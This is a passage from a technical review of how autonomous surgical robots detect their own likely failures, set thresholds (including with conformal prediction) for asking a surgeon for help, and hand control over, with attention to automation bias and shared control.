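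The score is 0 for three equal velocities and 3 × 4/24, or 0.5, for velocities of 10, 8 and 6 along one line. With limits meant to allow false alarms in 10% of successful runs, it detected an average of 69% of failures across eight simulated settings and one real robot, with a range of 40% to 94%. The best alternative, a classifier called SAFE that learns from labelled successes and failures, averaged 64%.

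Rao and colleagues report that the alarm came 17 to 34 chunks before the end of a failed simulated run. However, failed runs continue until time runs out, so the alarm may have come after the failure itself. In their example, the alarm came several chunks after a pitcher slipped from the gripper.

The score missed cases where the policy was confidently wrong, such as turning on one burner when the instruction was to turn off another. It also missed small precision errors, such as failing to press a microwave button squarely. That is a serious weakness for surgery, where a millimetre error can matter. However, each arm of a two-armed robot had its own score, and when the researchers covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's score raised an alarm after 1.2 seconds and the right arm's only after 16.5 seconds. A surgical robot might use separate scores to ask for help with one instrument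 while keeping control of the other.

Some vision-language-action models choose movements from a list and give each option a probability. OpenVLA, for instance, chooses each of seven parts of a movement from 256 options. Its uncertainty can be measured by *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and highest if all are equally likely. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the average entropy over a long simulated task had an AUROC of only 0.468 for detecting failure, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging hides short bursts of high entropy. If entropy is 1 for 450 steps and then 3 for 50, the average is 1.2, but the highest average over any 50 successive steps is 3.

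Using the highest average over a short window raised the AUROC to 0.699. The researchers raised it to 0.838 by also giving more weight to jerky movements and adjusting the weights of the seven parts, but that adjustment required labelled failures. The calculation adds almost no running time, but the best windows covered about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, so an alarm could lag behind a sudden mistake.

A change in uncertainty can give an earlier warning than the level of uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026) raises an alarm when uncertainty jumps from one moment to the next, much as the Utah robot used the change in disagreement. In seven real-world tasks, the warning came an average of 0.93 seconds before failure, or 1.54 seconds when the policy had broader prior training. The alarm thresholds allowed false alarms in 10% of successful runs.

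*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty in already trained policies. It warns that a network's last layer may keep only the information needed to output a velocity, and so lose the detail that makes a scene unusual.

None of these failure-detection tests involved a surgical task. The closest was Rao and colleagues' test, in which a real robot sorted medical supplies. Su and colleagues ran a general-purpose policy on a surgical phantom, but they used its uncertainty only to decide when to replan.

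### Checking the assumptions behind the robot's plans

Robots also fail when their designers' assumptions stop being true. A planner may depend on the camera being undistorted, the arm moving as commanded, or the tissue being attached where the scan shows it. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced *assumption-alignment tracking*, in which the robot monitors such assumptions directly.

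The designers list the assumptions and write a small program to check each one, plus others that measure progress. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, turn the readings v into a forecast of what the whole task will cost, for example in time:

expected total = cost so far + planned remaining cost × η(v)

The factor η is the ratio of actual to planned remaining time, and it comes from earlier runs with similar readings. Suppose a robot has worked for 40 seconds and its planner expects another 60. If η was 1.5 in similar runs, the forecast is 40 + 1.5 × 60 = 130 seconds, so a robot with a 120-second limit should expect to fail. In practice, η varies across similar runs, and the range of values gives a probability of finishing within the limit.

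Cao and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots navigating mazes and other spaces, and with a real robot arranging coloured blocks. The performance forecasts were accurate during the task, including when the researchers changed the surroundings or the hardware partway through.

A forecast can be wrong, so Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to estimate whether to trust it. Its inputs are how closely the current readings resemble earlier ones, how decisive the forecast is, how much of the expected cost the robot has already incurred, and how much of the task is complete. In the simulated navigation and block tasks, it separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones very well, even when the original forecasts separated success from failure much less well. Training required runs under both good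 and bad conditions. For the block task, about 10,100 of the 13,800 samples came from runs with a failing camera.

The approach would suit surgical systems that follow an explicit plan, such as one made from a CT scan. It suits learned policies less well, because nobody writes down the assumptions behind them. The choice of checks also matters. For example, acting on Yee and colleagues' check of the instruments' starting position would have caused two false alarms. Learning from past runs how much each violation matters should reduce such false alarms, but this requires collecting those runs.

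### What each kind of detector can miss

| Detector | What it can miss | When it warns | Computing | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among policies | Errors that all the policies share; events that do not change their outputs | After one movement in the Utah trials; 22 steps late for Empleo and colleagues' dropped needle | One run per policy, and several policies to train | Not for training, but the Utah group used some to set limits |
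| World model (FoMo-FD) | Strange starts; wrong actions that unfold normally; events out of view | About 1 second after failure begins | Four runs of a separate model per camera for each check | None |
| Unfamiliar images | Failures in which every image looks normal | From the first image if the scene is new | Usually one extra network | None |
| Signals from one policy | Confident mistakes and small errors of precision | From about 1.5 seconds before failure to several chunks after | From almost nothing to five runs | Sometimes, for tuning |
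| Classifier trained on failures (SAFE) | Probably failures unlike those in its training | During the run | One small extra network | Essential |
| Assumption tracking | Anything the designers did not list | Potentially before the task starts | Little, but a lot of design work | Runs under bad conditions |

The warning times come from different tasks and were measured from different points, so they give only a rough ranking. FoMo-FD's group counted forward from the start of a failure, *LM-X* counted back from it, and Rao and colleagues counted back from the end of the run. Among the tests here, only those on the dVRK and in simulated surgery compared several kinds of detector on surgical tasks.

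Combining detectors helps most when they miss different failures. With the fixed camera, counting an alarm from either FoMo-FD or logpZO caught 64.1% of failures, up from 46.2% for FoMo-FD alone, still without a false alarm in 80 successful runs. With the wrist camera, where detection was already 95.6%, the combination raised it to 97.2% but also raised false alarms from 2.5% to 3.8%.

Combining these signals would still be unlikely to stop a robot from neatly clipping the wrong duct. The policies could all agree, the image could look familiar, and the tissue could respond as it does in a successful run. To catch that error, someone would have to anticipate it and add a check of which duct is in the clip.

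## Setting the point at which the robot asks

Each of these detectors produces a number, and the robot asks for help only when that number passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the robot catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Statistics can predict how many of each to expect, but choosing a threshold requires judging how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

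### The cost of each error

Suppose that the robot will fail with probability p if it carries on, that a failure does harm C, and that a request costs a, which covers the surgeon's time and anything the surgeon has to leave undone. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C. If the surgeon is sure to succeed, asking costs a. The robot should therefore ask when

p × C > a, or equivalently p > a / C

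If a failure is 50 times as bad as a request for help, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 2%. If the surgeon might also fail, with probability q, asking lowers the chance of failure only from p to q, so the robot should ask when (p − q) × C > a, where p is the robot's chance of failing, C is the harm from a failure, and a is the burden of a request.

The harm from a failure, C, changes during an operation. When the robot moves a loose flap, C might be 50 times the burden of a request, a, and a 1% chance of failure doesn't justify asking. When the same instrument works beside an artery, C might be 1,000 times a, and the same 1% chance is enough to justify a request. A single threshold for the whole procedure doesn't account for this difference.

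The cost of a request also includes any harm to another patient whom the surgeon has to leave. To weigh that harm, Thompson and colleagues look for the rule that minimises

FN + P(failure | FP) × FP

where FN is the rate of missed failures, FP is the rate of false alarms, and P(failure | FP) is the chance that a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere. They treat all failures as equally bad, so the cost of a failure multiplies both terms and drops out. If a false alarm has a 2% chance of causing a failure elsewhere, 50 false alarms do as much harm as one missed failure.

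Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials on ex vivo tissue and succeeded in 19, so the comparison can include "never ask" and "always ask".

| Rule | Missed failures | False alarms | Best when one missed failure costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 21 | 0 | Fewer than 0.2 false alarms |
| Ask on position | 2 | 4 | 0.2 to 5 false alarms |
| Ask on rotation | 2 | 8 | Never best |
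| Ask on either | 1 | 9 | 5 to 10 false alarms |
| Always ask | 0 | 19 | More than 10 false alarms |

The combined rule avoids one missed failure but adds five false alarms, so it is better than the position rule only if a missed failure is worse than five false alarms. If correct requests also take the surgeon's time, the figure is six, because the combined rule makes 29 requests and the position rule makes 23. Most surgeons would probably consider an injury worse than ten false alarms. If so, given these counts, they should have the robot ask every time, which defeats the purpose of automating the task.

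That conclusion depends on how often the robot fails. If it failed in only 5 of every 100 operations and each rule kept the same error rates, switching from the position rule to the combined rule would add 25 false alarms per 100 operations and prevent about 0.24 missed failures. The break-even point would then rise from 5 false alarms per missed failure prevented to 105. A threshold that suits deliberately difficult trials can be far too cautious for routine work.

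The robot would need p to apply the cost rule directly, and most of these detectors don't provide it. For example, a fall of 0.2 in the disagreement between five networks is not a probability. Weighing the errors in recorded trials, as Thompson and colleagues did, is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next trial.

### A guarantee from ranks

*Conformal prediction* provides a guarantee of that kind, and the world-model detector FoMo-FD uses it to set its alarm limits. Vovk and collaborators developed the method over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

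Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful runs, and a team has recorded the peak failure score from each. If the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. If the team sets the threshold at the highest of the first 19 peak scores, a new successful run therefore has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This holds for any detector, good or bad, and for any distribution of scores.

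For N successful runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score in place k when the scores are in ascending order:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 30 runs and a 5% limit, 31 × 0.95 is 29.45, so k is 30 and the threshold is again the highest score seen. With 39 runs, it is the second highest. With 18 runs, k is 19, but there are only 18 scores. The threshold would then have to be infinite to keep to the limit, so the robot would never ask. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the minimum number of runs as (1 − α)/α, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. FoMo-FD's 19 runs per task were therefore just enough for a 5% limit.

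Successive camera images are nearly identical, so their scores are strongly correlated. Ranking whole runs by their peak scores still works, because only the runs need to be comparable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this approach to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. Empleo and colleagues' test instead allowed a 5% error at every step.

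The drawback is that one difficult moment sets the threshold for the whole run. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) represents each demonstration by its worst forecasting error, so its bounds widen whenever a single change of contact is hard to predict. In suturing, the forecasting errors as the needle enters the tissue might determine how much error the robot tolerates during the rest of the run.

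A threshold can instead vary over the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of the calibration runs to find the average score at each moment, and the other 70% to find how far above that average a successful run can go. The benefit is uncertain. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, thresholds that varied over the run reduced the wrist camera's detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5% and its false alarm rate from 2.5% to zero. With the fixed camera, these thresholds raised the detection rate from 46.2% to 50.6% and the false alarm rate from zero to 5%.

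None of these thresholds limits missed failures, because all the calibration runs were successful. A detector that gave each run a random score would meet the 5% limit on false alarms but catch only about 5% of failures. In FoMo-FD's tests, a detector based on the spread of the world model's predicted outcomes did about as badly.

### Calibrating on failures

The same reasoning can limit missed failures if the calibration runs are failures. If the threshold is the lowest score among 19 failed runs, a new failed run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower and going unnoticed. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to a system that warns drivers and a robot that grasps objects. The share of missed failures stayed within the chosen limit, and in many of the set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered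 a warning. But the method doesn't guarantee a low rate of false alarms, and a robot with a poor detector would have to ask nearly all the time to stay within the limit.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system that learns from human examples of failure. A person watches the robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe, and the system stores the robot's state at that moment. In later runs it warns whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of a stored state. The system uses the rank argument to set that distance so that it misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs. Around 25 stops can be enough. Feldman and colleagues suggest the method for limits that are hard to write down, such as how gently a surgical robot must treat soft tissue, but they tested it on small drones.

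Surgical teams can collect failures on phantoms and dead tissue but hardly on patients, and many of those failures will be staged. FoMo-FD caught staged failures more often than natural ones, so a detector whose threshold was calibrated on staged failures would probably miss more natural ones than the stated limit allows.

A team with 19 successes and 19 failures can calculate both thresholds. If no successful run scores above 40 and no failed run scores below 50, any threshold between 40 and 50 keeps both false alarms and missed failures within 5%. If the lowest failed run scores 30 instead, a threshold of 30 limits missed failures and one of 40 limits false alarms, but no threshold does both. To get both guarantees, the team needs a detector that better separates successful and failed runs.

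### New patients and repeated tasks

The rank argument requires the new run and the calibration runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Thirty runs on one organ show only how the robot's scores vary on that organ. If the new run is on another patient's organ, it may well score higher than all thirty, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

One remedy is to count patients instead of runs, using only the highest score from each patient. A 5% limit then requires at least 19 patients. With six patients, the lowest possible limit is one in seven, or about 14%, however many runs the robot made on each.

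Conditions can also change while the robot and task stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in surroundings and operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes two existing corrections. The first gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which requires estimating how much more or less common each kind of case has become. The second adjusts the limit as results come in, which is difficult in surgery because once the surgeon takes over, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false.

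Even when the new patients resemble the old ones, the limit applies only to the average false-alarm rate across all patients. If one gallbladder in ten is inflamed, a robot that raised false alarms on half of the inflamed ones and none of the others would have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for every kind of case without further assumptions.

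Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. The theory assumes a fresh calibration set each time, whereas a hospital would calibrate once and then treat many patients. They tested this on a program that names the tissue in images of colon samples by giving a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. When they calibrated it on only 10 images, 19% of the calibrations led to sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, that shortfall disappeared.

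If the threshold is set at the highest of 19 independent scores, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the robot's true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. To be 95% confident that a threshold set this way keeps false alarms to 5%, a team needs at least 59 successful runs, which is also the minimum number of reward samples for the sufficiency test.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose an operation includes 20 retractions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The average is one false alarm per operation, but the surgeon might get one in most operations, or none in 19 operations and 20 in the next because that patient's tissue is unusual. The conformal limit allows both. Luo and colleagues note that correlation hardly matters to an individual driver, who rarely meets more than one dangerous situation, but it matters to a company whose whole fleet might miss warnings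 together. A surgeon supervising several robots has the same problem as the company.

### Valid limits that are too wide to use

*Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin et al., 2025) shows that a correct guarantee can still be of little practical use. The study used video of 144 operations to remove pituitary tumours through the nose. Its network uses 64 frames to forecast how the instrument will move over the next 8, and the predicted direction is off by 47° on average. Conformal prediction adds a range of directions and a range of lengths that should contain the real movement with a chosen probability. The researchers calibrated these ranges on six patients, tested them on four others, and repeated this with 20 different splits of the patients' data.

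The basic method's range of directions contained the true direction 69.8% of the time, against a target of 70%, so calibration worked. But the range averaged 112°, nearly a third of a circle. A version that adapts the range to each scene reduced the average to about 104°.

Getting both direction and length right was harder. If each range is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 49% of the time. In the tests, both were right 44% to 46% of the time. The simplest correction splits the permitted error between the two ranges, so that each has to be right 85% of the time. With this correction, both were right 68% to 70% of the time, but the range of directions grew to about 212°, more than half a circle. A robot that asked for help whenever its range included the direction of a vessel would ask most of the time, and a surgical target would be much stricter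 than 70%.

The results for length also varied a lot depending on how the data were divided. Coverage averaged 68% for the basic method, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Sangalli and colleagues attribute this to instruments leaving the view, and the small number of patients probably contributed. In the published reviews of their paper, one reviewer noted that lighting and the instruments' appearance can change over hours of surgery, and that the study did not address how these changes would affect calibration. Sangalli and colleagues also did not ask surgeons whether the forecasts would help them.

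### Asking a question in words

When the robot is unsure what the surgeon wants, handing over the instruments is a disruptive way to find out. A spoken question may take a few seconds, and because it is less disruptive, the robot is justified in asking at a lower probability of error.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask such questions. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence. Calibration on 400 scenarios with known answers sets a cut-off that the right option exceeds in, say, 85% of cases. The robot carries out an option if it is the only one above the cut-off, and asks the person to choose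 if there are several. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot would ask if the confidences were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, but not if they were 0.90 and 0.05.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They also made the cut-off stricter in case the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance, the problem that Kladny and colleagues describe. KnowNo limits wrong actions, because the calibration data consist of right answers, but it doesn't limit unnecessary questions.

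A real robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences had a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot settled on a right action 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the action. A surgical robot could also confirm which vessel to clip and then place the clip badly. With a weaker language model, the kitchen robot still settled on a right action 87% of the time, but its rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%.

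Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), at Nagoya University, applied the idea to instructions that surgeons give to a robotic assistant. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, a language model rates each instruction for ambiguity in five ways. For example, "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" is ambiguous, while an order to tilt a named endoscope 30 degrees downward is clear. The system compares the ratings with those of labelled examples. It accepts an instruction as clear only if the ratings are typical of clear examples and would be among the most unusual 10% for ambiguous ones. Otherwise it can ask for a specific detail, such as the location of the tissue to be cut.

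The better of two language models classified 82.5% of 40 instructions correctly. But it recognised only three of the five instructions whose ambiguity could endanger a patient, and the cost rule calls for the lowest threshold for instructions of this kind.

*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes the group's next system, which also looks at the endoscope image. If the surgeon says "cut", the system identifies the instruments and tissue in view and checks a list of what each instrument can do. The researchers tested it on 60 requests paired with scenes from gallbladder operations. All 60 were ambiguous as worded, but the images contained enough information to resolve them. The system resolved 35, left 9 ambiguous and marked 16 as uncertain, so it would have asked the surgeon 25 questions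 that a better system could have answered from the image.

Asking those 25 questions was safer than guessing. But the test included no requests that were still ambiguous given the image, so it could not measure how often the system would act when it should have asked. The 120 calibration examples did include such requests, along with requests that were clear from the start. Because the test requests were of a different kind from the calibration examples, the conformal guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

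### What small trials can prove

The position rule missed 2 of 21 failures in the Utah trials, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 30%. At a true rate of 30%, the rule would miss two or fewer in about one of every 40 such experiments, and at about 1%, it would miss two or more about as rarely. The combined rule missed one failure, which gives a range of about 0.1% to 24%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, and a single trial on beef accounts for the whole difference in missed failures. The break-even figure of five false alarms is correct for those 40 trials, but it is a weak basis for choosing a rule for future trials.

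Even if the robot had caught all 21 failures, the team could have been 95% confident only that its miss rate was below about 13%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test would need about 300 failures with no misses, because a robot that misses 1% of failures would still catch 299 in a row just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). A single miss raises the requirement to about 470 failures.

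Luo and colleagues make a similar calculation for a 5% limit. A warning system that misses 5% of dangerous situations would catch 30 out of 30 about a fifth of the time, so catching all 30 does not prove that a system's miss rate is below 5%. Conformal prediction can provide a 5% limit from the same 30 cases because the limit applies to the average miss rate over many possible calibrations, but proving that one particular system meets it takes more data.

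In tests on 320 failures, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% using the wrist camera, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.8% to 97.4%. That interval is narrow, but it applies to a mixture of failures that the researchers chose. For the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself, the interval is roughly 79% to 93%. Even when the detector caught all ten failures of one kind, such as tissue slipping from the gripper, its true miss rate for that kind could be as high as 26%.

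These requirements specify a number of failures, so a better robot takes longer to test. A robot that fails in half its attempts produces 300 failures in about 600 attempts, while one that fails in 5% needs about 6,000 attempts.

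## Passing control to the surgeon and back

Even a perfectly chosen threshold determines only when the robot raises an alarm. A full handover has six steps: the robot raises the alarm and brings its instruments to a safe hold, then the surgeon works out what is happening, takes control, corrects the problem and gives control back. The Utah trials by Thompson and colleagues on chicken and beef left out the last step, because a person finished every task that the robot passed on.

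Passing control to the surgeon can go wrong if, for example, the robot raises an alarm while it is holding a flap of tissue under tension or has pushed a curved needle halfway through the edge of a wound.

| Step | Flap under tension | Needle half inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The flap has already begun to tear | The needle is already too deep |
| Safe hold | Holding on keeps straining the flap, and letting go drops it over the operating area | The tissue moves with the patient's breathing and drags on the needle |
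| Understanding | The image doesn't show how hard the gripper is pulling | The tissue hides the needle's tip |
| Takeover | A small jolt tears the flap | A small jolt levers the needle sideways |
| Correction | Regripping the flap loses the view behind it | The surgeon has to finish or reverse a path that the robot chose |
| Return | The surgeon's new grip is unlike any in the robot's training | The robot's estimate of the needle's position is out of date |

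### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm is early enough if somebody can still rescue the task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. They saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every eight or ten steps so that they could return to any saved moment and try something else.

They studied two general-purpose policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, on household tasks. From each saved moment they tested, they ran the task several times with the policy carrying on, and several more times with a fixed script that stopped the arm, put down anything it was holding, backed away and let the policy try again. A moment counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing in the remaining time was at least 50%.

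OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs on the main set of tasks. In 52 of those failures, the policy could not recover from any saved moment by carrying on. In the other 14, the last recoverable moment came at a median of step 44 out of 220. That was typically 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before dropping it, so the policy had often lost its chance to recover before it made an obvious mistake. A detector that monitored for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average.

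With the script available, 33 of the 66 failures had a recoverable moment, and the last such moment came at a median of step 64. The deadline for an alarm therefore depends on the response to it. A skilled surgeon can probably rescue situations that a fixed script can't, which would make the deadline later, but nobody has measured this on tissue. The wrong response can also make the deadline earlier. In a test where the researchers had weakened the policy with random disturbances, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43, out of 51.

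When the policy carried on, every detector in the study raised its alarm too late in more than half of the recoverable failures it caught. These late alarms partly reflect how early the chance to recover disappears. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, an alarm at a random moment would also have been late about 73% of the time. Earlier warnings may be possible, since *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) predicted failures from the internal activity of a related policy, OpenVLA, before the robot reached an estimated point of no return.

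Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether acting on the alarms saved time. If every alarm stopped the run and started it again, even a detector that recognised each failure immediately would save time only if it raised false alarms in fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. That limit doesn't apply to surgery, because the calculation counts only the time lost to a failure and assumes that a restart takes as long as ten ordinary runs. A torn duct is much worse than lost time, which justifies more false alarms, but a surgeon can't undo an operation and start again.

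All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the time limit. Tissue can fail much faster. A flap may stretch for several seconds and then tear in a fraction of a second, leaving little time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

### Holding still

Stopping the motors may not make the patient safe. Suppose a gripper pulls a flap with 1 newton of force, and every further millimetre of stretch adds 0.2 newtons. If the robot locks its joints and the patient's breathing moves the tissue 5 mm away, the force doubles. A gripper that held the force constant would follow the tissue, but it would need a reliable force sensor, and if the flap began to tear, it would keep pulling the tear open. A robot could limit both problems by holding the force steady only within a small permitted range of movement.

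A robot that is driving a needle may be safer going a little further before it stops for the surgeon. Once the needle has passed through the tissue, it is stable and the surgeon can see its tip, whereas stopping halfway leaves the tip hidden and the tissue under load. The *RESCUE* experiments offer some indirect support for waiting. In eight of the 20 failures that the researchers examined closely, the script's chance of success rose again at some point, so a later moment could be better for intervening.

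Finishing the pass makes sense only if the robot can still locate the needle. If the alarm came because the needle slipped, more movement could make things worse. A robot would need different holds for different alarms, and a limit that applies during every hold. The ellipsoid that Empleo and colleagues placed around the stitch could serve as that limit.

The hold also has to last until the surgeon is ready. A surgeon at the console might respond in seconds, but one supervising another operation could take minutes. Tissue that tolerates a firm grip for ten seconds may lose its blood supply over ten minutes. A robot could plan for this if it had an estimate of the surgeon's likely response time.

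### How long a surgeon needs

Nobody appears to have measured how long surgeons take to resume control from a robot that asks for help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that few mentioned *out-of-the-loop* problems, in which people who have not been controlling a process become worse at noticing and correcting its faults. None had followed clinicians forward in time to test for these problems systematically.

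Without that measurement, a hospital can't know how early an alarm has to come. The available warnings are short. *LM-X* gives about a second, and FoMo-FD gives none because it detects a failure only after it has begun. A surgeon who has to look away from another screen, find the instruments and take hold of the controls will almost certainly need longer, so the hold has to protect the patient for the first few seconds.

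The surgeon also needs information that the camera image doesn't show, including what the robot was trying to do, how hard each gripper is pulling and which reading triggered the alarm. A robot could display all of this, but explaining how it interpreted the situation may also persuade the surgeon that the interpretation is right.

### Whether the surgeon is a reliable backstop

People tend to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. An experiment with 19 surgeons suggests that this bias is strong even in decisions about where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an article in a surgical newsletter, reports that an AI system marked suggested incisions on images, and the surgeons accepted or rejected them. They accepted 43 of 71 incorrect suggestions (60.6%) and only a somewhat higher share of correct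 ones (76.9%).

Overall, the surgeons made the right choice 65.4% of the time. Together, these percentages imply that about 160 of 231 suggestions were correct, so a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time. The surgeons rejected 28 bad suggestions but also about 37 good ones. If five in every 100 suggestions were bad and surgeons checked them equally well, they would accept about three of the five bad ones and reject about 22 good ones.

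The experiment tested advice, not requests for help, and a request might affect surgeons differently. An alarm implies that the robot may be wrong, so it should make the surgeon more wary than a suggested incision, which implies that the system knows where to cut. The result applies more directly to a robot that asks the surgeon to approve its plan, as the ALISS project intends to do with proposed cuts.

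*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. A surgical robot that usually performs well would build the same trust without anyone intending it.

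The bias can be weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts assessed tissue images with and without AI help, and automation bias in its purest form appeared in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors worse. The bias may have been weaker partly because the pathologists had already reached a judgment they could compare with the suggestion. A robot could likewise show the surgeon the live view first and its own interpretation a moment later, if the hold leaves enough time.

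The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra work. A surgeon supervising a robot might need only one tap on a pedal to approve its plan, but would have to take over the instruments to reject it. Making the two options equally easy would remove one reason to approve a bad plan.

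The errors described so far all involve accepting something the system proposed. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the system gave no alert, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*. This form is more dangerous with a robot that asks for help, because surgeons may treat its silence as a sign that all is well. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that withholding the AI's uncertain answers from hospital clinicians made its errors less harmful overall but led the clinicians to miss more problems.

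A surgeon who turns to other work, relying on the robot to call for help, will not catch failures that the robot misses, though one who watched continuously might. The surgeon is therefore a much more useful backup for failures that trigger an alarm than for those the robot misses.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, warns that surgeons can in effect abdicate decisions to such systems. Training can reduce or increase this risk. Trainees who always work with step-by-step guidance may complete operations without learning how to manage a failure, a skill they need when a robot hands over control. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends testing whether trainees still perform well without the guidance.

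### Taking hold of the instruments

When a takeover starts, the surgeon's hands and the robot's instruments are usually in different positions, so an instrument would jump if it immediately copied the absolute position of the surgeon's hand. A console can avoid this by copying only movements made after the takeover, and by waiting until the handle is turned the same way as the gripper. Both precautions take time, and the instrument has to stay in its hold until then.

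The robot could also give up control gradually. In *shared control*, the instrument follows a weighted combination of the two commands:

movement = c × robot's command + (1 − c) × surgeon's command

The weight c can rise and fall with the robot's confidence. With c = 0.75, the robot does most of the steering, and as c falls towards 0, the surgeon takes over smoothly. Saeidi and colleagues (2018) tried confidence-based sharing with the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, an experimental system for operating on soft tissue. The robot cut along a marked pattern with an electrically heated tool while blood hid part of the line. The robot could follow the visible parts accurately, and an operator could see where the line had to continue under the blood.

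Blending suits a task like this because the robot and the operator follow the same line and their commands differ only by small amounts. It works badly when their commands go in different directions. If the robot commands 4 mm to the left of a vessel and the surgeon commands 4 mm to the right, a weight of 0.75 on the robot's command moves the instrument 2 mm to the left, and it may hit the vessel that both commands would have avoided. In that case the surgeon needs full control at once.

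The surgeon and the robot can also work against each other even when the task succeeds. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026), two people steered a simulated instrument with a handle that pushes back on the hand. Every run succeeded with one version of the system, but the person's force and the robot's pointed in opposing directions about 59% of the time, and the handle's position differed from the instrument's by about 30 mm. The study tested one simple task, with only five runs for each version, and calculated the person's force instead of measuring it.

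Opposing forces would matter most at the moment of handover. Suppose the robot is pushing an instrument to the left with 2 newtons, and the surgeon is pushing to the right with 2 newtons to cancel it. If the robot lets go suddenly, the surgeon's unopposed push makes the instrument lurch to the right. If the instrument is holding a half-inserted needle, the lurch pushes the needle against the tissue. Reducing the robot's force over about half a second would give the surgeon time to relax, but would slow the takeover.

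### Correcting the problem

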